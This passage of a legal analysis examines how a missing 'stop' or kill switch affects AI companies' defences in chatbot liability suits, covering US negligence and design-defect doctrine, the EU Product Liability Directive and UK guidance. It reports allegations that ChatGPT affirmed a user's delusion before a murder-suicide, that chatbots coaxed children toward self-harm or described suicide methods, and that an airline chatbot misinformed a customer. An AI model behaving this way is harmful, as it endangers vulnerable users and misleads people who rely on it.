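The Garcia ruling comes closest to addressing the first pattern, but the judge only assumed that the app's design was defective. The order in the stalking case relates to the third pattern, but it kept a block in place without deciding whether OpenAI was wrong to restore the account in August. No reported ruling addresses alarms that weren't tied to any action or switches that were used too late.

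The Raine case could eventually fill part of that gap. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate it with 11 other suits and paused them all until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) names the group "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The name reflects the plaintiffs' claims, not a court finding that ChatGPT is a product.

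The same group includes a suit over the death of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. A related case continues in federal court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop that case, but the decision appears to have addressed whether two cases could run side by side, not the safeguards.

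The Tumbler Ridge cases have produced the most useful ruling for establishing the facts. OpenAI wanted to keep the attacker's full chat history secret, partly to protect the Canadian police investigation. The province and the school district replied that this would hide more than 4,000 pages. The judge rejected most of OpenAI's request and set 8 December for the release, with weapon-making instructions and some names removed. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, applied to ChatGPT. According to Global News, she also called ChatGPT's responses to the attacker a central issue in the cases.

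On 17 December, the judge is due to consider OpenAI's request to move the cases to British Columbia. If she grants it, a Canadian court may decide whether a company that bans a dangerous user also has to call the police.

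## How a missing stop weakens a legal defence

No reported ruling has held an AI company liable for lacking a stop, so lawyers who say that a missing stop weakens a defence have to reason from cases about barges, power tools and websites. Much of their reasoning is sound, but it is stronger against some defences than others.

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, plaintiffs in chatbot cases usually combine product liability claims, such as defective design or failure to warn, with a claim that the company negligently failed to add reasonable safeguards. The table lists the company's main defences.

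| Defence | How a missing stop can hurt it | How far courts have gone |
|---|---|---|
| "We took reasonable care" | The stop may have cost less than the harm it would have prevented | They accept this reasoning in ordinary negligence cases, but none has applied it to an AI stop |
| "No safer design was feasible" | The stop may be the safer design | One appeals court upheld a verdict over a saw with no automatic stop |
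| "We could not foresee it" | The company's own alarms suggest that it could | They accept earlier warnings as evidence, but whether an unread software alarm counts is unsettled |
| "The user or the AI caused it" | The stop may have been meant to prevent exactly what the user did | They often accept this for users, and a California statute bars blaming the AI's autonomy |
| "We followed the standards" | The standard may call for a stop, or may be too low | They treat compliance as evidence of care, but rarely as a complete defence |

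### Reasonable care and the price of a switch

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody is hurt as a result. The best-known American test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless to omit a precaution when:

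B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Hand decided that the barge's owner should have kept somebody aboard during working hours, so the case is a fairly good parallel for an AI company that has nobody on call.

Suppose a company supplies purchasing agents to 1,000 shops. Each year there is a 2% chance of a fault that would cost the shops $20 million, so P × L is $400,000. A way to freeze every agent, with staff on call and regular drills, would cost $200,000 a year. At first sight, the company is negligent if it doesn't have one.

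However, a stop prevents only the loss that would have come after it takes effect. If the freeze prevented three-quarters of the loss, it would save $300,000 a year and still be worth building. If slow detection meant that the freeze prevented only 40%, it would save $160,000, and the company could reasonably decline to build it. B also includes the cost of needless stops. If they cost the shops another $150,000 a year, B would rise to $350,000 and the company would have a good defence even with fast detection.

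Juries seldom do this arithmetic, because judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful company would have done, and any price put on a life is disputed. The formula is still useful because it separates the cost of building a stop from the cost of using it. A company that can already close accounts has paid most of B. A plaintiff then only has to justify the cost of a rule for when to close them and of someone to apply it, so a missing rule is harder to defend than missing technology.

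### The saw without an automatic stop

In a design-defect case, many American states require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The closest precedent for a missing stop is *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (2011), a First Circuit appeal about a table saw.

Carlos Osorio was cutting wood on a building site in 2005 when his hand slipped into the blade of a $179 Ryobi saw. Five years earlier, the inventor Stephen Gass had shown Ryobi SawStop, a device that detects contact with flesh, stops the blade at once and pulls it down into the saw. No major manufacturer had adopted it. Gass testified that it would add less than $150 to the price, which could still mean an increase of more than 80%. The jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million.

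Ryobi argued on appeal that a saw with the device would be heavier and much more expensive. The jury had also heard that wet wood could trigger the device by mistake. The appeals court upheld the verdict. Under Massachusetts law, a jury balances five factors: how grave the danger is, how likely it is, whether a safer design is mechanically feasible, what it would cost, and what drawbacks it would have for the product and its users. Extra cost and weight therefore counted against Osorio's design but did not defeat his claim. The rest of the industry's decision to leave the device out did not defeat it either.

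AI companies would raise similar objections about false alarms, computing costs and competitors' practices. Under the reasoning in *Osorio*, a jury could weigh all of these and still find for the plaintiff.

Ryobi also argued that Osorio was really attacking every cheap, portable saw. Courts usually reject claims that a whole category of product is defective, but the First Circuit replied that the two sides had debated a specific alternative. This matters for chatbots because banning all discussion of suicide would make a substantially different product, while blocking practical help with a method would change almost nothing else.

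*Osorio* has limits as a precedent. The court decided only that a reasonable jury could find for Osorio, so another jury could reject the same claim. Massachusetts law is also favourable to plaintiffs. In an earlier snowmobile case, the state's highest court upheld a verdict for a plaintiff who had suggested no alternative design. A saw is plainly a product, while OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is one. SawStop also responds to a clear physical signal, which a conversation with a suicidal person doesn't provide.

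California, where many of the AI suits are pending, favours plaintiffs even more in one respect. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. An AI company would then have to explain why it left out a stop.

The feasibility defence is probably strongest for physical harms, including self-harm after a chatbot conversation, where Perez found that the technology for a stop was usually missing. Even then, a defendant would have to explain why it hadn't built one.

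### Alarms as proof of foresight

A company is generally liable only for harm it could have foreseen. An alarm may help prove that the company could have foreseen the harm, but how much it proves depends on what the plaintiff says the company should have done.

Suppose a company's classifier raises 10,000 alarms a week and 2% of them are real. The company has good reason to think that about 200 users are in danger, although it doesn't know which ones. Under negligence law, it is usually enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the company couldn't have named the victim. The alarms would make it hard for the company to deny that it could foresee users being in crisis, and so hard to justify having no safeguard for them. They would prove much less about a particular user who had set off one alarm. Several hundred alarms on one account, as the Raine family alleges, would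 be far stronger evidence.

A duty to warn an outsider normally requires more specific knowledge than a duty to stop a model's replies. California's rule for psychotherapists, for example, applies only if there is a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. An alarm could therefore oblige a company to stop its model's replies without obliging it to call the police.

Courts have not settled whether a company "knows" about a detector's score that no employee has read. They normally treat what employees learn at work as the company's knowledge, but software isn't an employee. This may not matter much in an ordinary negligence claim, because a plaintiff can also win by showing that the company should have known. A company that builds a detector and ignores its output would have difficulty arguing that it had no way of knowing.

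The question matters more for punitive damages. In California, these can require that the defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety and that somebody senior did this or approved it. A decision by senior managers to overrule their own safety reviewers might meet that test, but an unread log rarely would.

### Blaming the user or the machine

A defendant can argue that somebody else's act broke the causal chain between its conduct and the harm. Courts traditionally treated suicide and deliberate crime as breaking the chain. The main exception applies when the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A company that should have had a safeguard against suicide can't easily argue that a suicide was an unexpected break in the chain. Courts differ on how far the exception goes, and some still treat suicide as a free choice that ends the defendant's responsibility.

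A milder defence is that the user was careless, which usually only reduces damages. Osorio had not used the saw's blade guard, and the jury found him 35% at fault. He argued that customers often removed the guard and that Ryobi should have designed the saw with that in mind. The 35% reduction would have cut his $1.5 million award to $975,000, but he received the full amount because the jury also found that Ryobi had breached an implied warranty that the saw was fit for use. OpenAI says that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT. His family can argue, as Osorio did, that the misuse was common enough that the company should have planned for it.

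California has removed one version of this defence. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section, better known by its bill number, AB 316, took effect in January 2026. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) quotes the bill's author citing cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

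If the furniture shop's purchasing agent damaged a supplier's records, neither the shop nor the agent's developer could escape liability by saying that the agent had acted on its own. Both could still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent's behaviour, or blame each other. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right, because an AI system has no legal personality and so couldn't be held liable anyway. The law may mainly push defendants towards arguing about foreseeability, where a plaintiff will ask what monitoring the defendants had and why nobody stopped the agent.

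In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misinformed a customer, even though the airline tried to distance itself from the chatbot. Wong notes in *Counsel* magazine that the tribunal found a duty of care without citing any authority, so the decision is a weak precedent. He argues that English courts would probably reach a similar result, and that the extent of the duty would depend on how the company presents its chatbot.

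### Following the standards

Companies often defend themselves by saying they did what everyone else does. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another opinion by Hand, tugboats lost two barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried them, but the court held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. American courts usually treat compliance with a standard as evidence of care, but a jury can reject that evidence.

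A few statutes give compliance more weight. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) contains a defence for a company that both substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI, or another recognised framework, and discovers its own violation through an internal review.

Only the Texas attorney general can enforce that law, and the defence applies only in the attorney general's suits. A bereaved family claiming negligence would sue under a different body of law, so the company couldn't use this defence against them. The Texas prohibition closest to these cases also covers only systems developed or deployed with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, and few plaintiffs allege that intent.

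A stop could still help a company in Texas, where the attorney general must give 60 days' notice and can't sue if the company fixes the violation and documents the repair in that time. A company that can switch off the offending function on the first day has a much better chance of meeting the deadline. If the violation continues, the penalty can reach $40,000 a day, or $1.2 million over 30 days.

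Plaintiffs can also use standards against the companies that cite them. If a developer tells customers that it follows NIST's framework, which calls for a way to deactivate a system, a plaintiff can ask to see the mechanism and to know who is responsible for it. This is an inference from how courts treat voluntary standards in other industries, since no reported AI case has been decided on this point.

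### The EU's new product liability rules

European claimants will soon be able to avoid some of these arguments. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It imposes strict liability, so a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the Directive treats software as a product even when a company supplies it as an online service, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore fail under the Directive.

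Only people, not companies, can claim, and their claims can cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. A customer who lost only money because of a chatbot's false promise would need another legal basis.

#### Control after launch

Under the old rules, a manufacturer had a defence if the defect arose after the product's release. Under the new rules, a product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A court can consider the whole period until that control ends. The manufacturer also loses the old defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

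A developer that hosts its own model controls it for as long as it runs. Suppose the developer launches a model in January, learns in March that it encourages users to stop taking their medicine, and leaves it running until June. The developer couldn't escape liability for an injury in May by proving that the fault was absent in January.

The Directive does not list a missing stop as a defect, so a court would have to decide whether the public was entitled to expect one. The answer should become clearer for high-risk systems when the AI Act's stop-button rule applies, from December 2027 at the earliest. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* explains that courts will presume a defect if a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage that occurred. A high-risk system without the required stop would probably meet that condition, although no court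 has yet had to decide this.

#### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include alarm logs and records of who decided to leave a system running. If the company does not comply, the court will presume the product was defective. The company can try to rebut this presumption, but may struggle without records.

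Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This would help a family that can't explain why a model produced a particular reply, but they would still have to show that the reply probably contributed to the harm.

#### When and where it applies

The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so both sets of rules will apply for some years, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) points out. A substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules. Developers replace their models so often that the new rules will probably cover most chatbots fairly soon, but lawyers are likely to argue about which updates are substantial.

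Each member state also has to put the Directive into national law. As of June 2026, only Hungary had adopted its legislation and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Several may have finished since. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Ireland had still not published a draft, though its government had said it would meet the deadline.

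A delay in passing national law matters because people can't normally enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until a country passes its law, a claimant there may have to rely on the old rules, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive where they can.

A separate directive would have made it easier to sue for negligence involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

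### The UK statement on AI harms

Britain's strict liability law covers AI in physical goods such as robots, but probably not software alone. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed extending the law to software and AI. Its final report is due in late 2027, so for now most claims without a contract will depend on negligence.

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge, published the main guide to how English courts might handle such claims. This legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out how existing law applies to unintended harm. It isn't binding, but Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects courts to consider it and find it persuasive.

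Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the two passages most relevant to a missing stop. Under the first, a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable when its AI system causes harm by acting autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. Under the second, a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses the system, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse.

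In its passage on misuse, the taskforce comes close to saying that a company can be liable for not using a kill switch. But it doesn't settle when a company should have acted, and it adds that liability for a general-purpose model would require more extreme circumstances.

The taskforce also thinks a developer could conceivably be liable for creating a "source of danger" by releasing a model without suitable safeguards, though it expects such cases to be rare. It compares the developer to a knife manufacturer who knows that some customers will commit crimes. In *AI liability*, A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do much more damage. Unlike a knife manufacturer, a company that hosts a model can also cut off a user during an attack.

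Deployers also face legal risk themselves. A hospital with a duty to patients that it can't delegate could be liable for another company's faulty diagnostic tool, even if the hospital had taken every reasonable step. Slaughter and May notes that when a chatbot makes a false statement, the taskforce would focus on careless decisions about design, testing and deployment, which could include launching without a stop.

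A missing stop can also hurt the party suing. The taskforce says courts may reduce damages if the claimant failed to intervene when errors first appeared. If the furniture shop kept a faulty chatbot running for a week after the first complaints, it might recover less from the developer.

### What still protects a company

#### No general duty to rescue

Under American and English law, a bystander usually has no duty to save a stranger. A company could argue that a user's crisis began elsewhere and that the law doesn't require a software firm to intervene. This is a serious defence against the claim that the company should have called the police or a parent.

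The defence is much weaker when the plaintiff claims that the company should have stopped its own model. A company whose chatbot is explaining a suicide method is contributing to the danger, and the plaintiff is only asking the company to stop.

A company can also take on a duty by choosing to offer protection. American courts may hold it liable if it provides that protection carelessly and somebody relies on it, as a parent might rely on an alert. The UK taskforce similarly suggests that a developer that issues safety updates may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care.

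#### Proof that a stop would have worked

Causation may be the company's best defence. A claimant normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's failure. Suppose research showed that ending the model's harmful replies and offering a crisis line would prevent 30% of deaths in a certain group. If 100 people in that group died without these measures, the measures would have saved 30 of them. But if nothing distinguished one case from another, each family could show only a 30% chance that their relative would have lived. The law requires more than 50%, so the company would owe nothing.

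Part of the proof is easier with software because experts can replay a conversation with the safeguard switched on and find the message at which it would have triggered, provided the company has kept the model and the records. They still can't determine from the replay what the person would have done next.

English law has some ways around this problem. Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts may ask whether a defendant materially contributed to the damage or, in limited cases, materially increased the risk. They may also draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records caused the uncertainty. But no English court has yet applied these exceptions in a case about an AI stop.

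#### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as publishers of information that someone else provides. *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019) is one of the most helpful precedents for companies sued over a missing stop. A man's former partner used a dating app to impersonate him and send strangers to his home. The man complained repeatedly and argued that the app should have had features to stop this. The court upheld the dismissal of his claims, largely because the harm came from another user's content.

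Section 230 may not help a chatbot company much, since the model writes the reply itself. Courts also allow some claims about a service's own design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the court let parents sue over a feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged their sons to drive too fast. Section 230 probably offers more protection when an AI tool only carries messages that users wrote.

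The First Amendment argument is stronger. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two readers needed liver transplants after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, but the court refused to apply product liability to the book's ideas. A company can argue that a chatbot's advice deserves the same treatment, and that fear of lawsuits would make the company block legal and valuable conversations.

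A company's comparison of its chatbot to a book is a stronger defence when the claim concerns what the model said than when it concerns a missing stop. A publisher can't detect that a reader is about to eat the wrong mushroom, but a chatbot company may have an alarm that flags the conversation. The judge in *Garcia* made a similar distinction between an app's design and its ideas, but that ruling came at an early stage of the case, and no appeals court has tested the distinction for a missing stop.

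### Whether a detector makes the company's position worse

Some companies may worry that a detector creates evidence against them, and that a jury will be angrier about an unused switch than a missing one. In a related allegation, Osorio said saw manufacturers had avoided SawStop because they understood that if one adopted it, the others would be more exposed to lawsuits.

Suppose that without a detector, a company faces ten serious incidents a year and loses 20% of the resulting lawsuits. With a detector, its records raise its chance of losing each suit to 40%:

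| Arrangement | Incidents | Chance of losing each suit | Suits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Detector with no action attached | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Detector with a slow stop | 6 | 40% | 2.4 |
| Detector with a fast stop | 4 | 40% | 1.6 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the worry has some basis. If the records double the chance of losing, the stop must prevent more than half the incidents to improve the company's legal position. The company is in the worst position if its alarms lead to no response. It can avoid this by setting a rule for responding to each alarm and recording why staff did or didn't act, since a jury is more likely to forgive a documented judgment than a failure to act with no explanation.

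A&O Shearman considers the same perverse incentive to withhold safety updates, but thinks the risk of doing so will probably outweigh it. If a court finds that the company owed a duty after all, withholding an update may breach the standard of care. More people may also be hurt and sue. Deliberate ignorance is also becoming harder. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots in California must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

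#### Safeguards added after the harm

A company may also hesitate to add a stop after an incident because doing so could look like an admission. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defective design. But the plaintiff can use it for other purposes, such as proving that a stop was feasible if the company claims it wasn't.

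California's state courts protect defendants less. Their rule also excludes later repairs as proof of negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court held that it doesn't apply to strict product liability. The Raine family's case is in state court and the Tumbler Ridge suits are in federal court, so the courts could treat similar evidence differently.

The federal rule covers only measures that came after the injury in the case. OpenAI introduced alerts to parents in September 2025, after Adam Raine's death but before Mathias Habib's, so the rule would not stop the Habib family from using those alerts as evidence of what OpenAI could already do.
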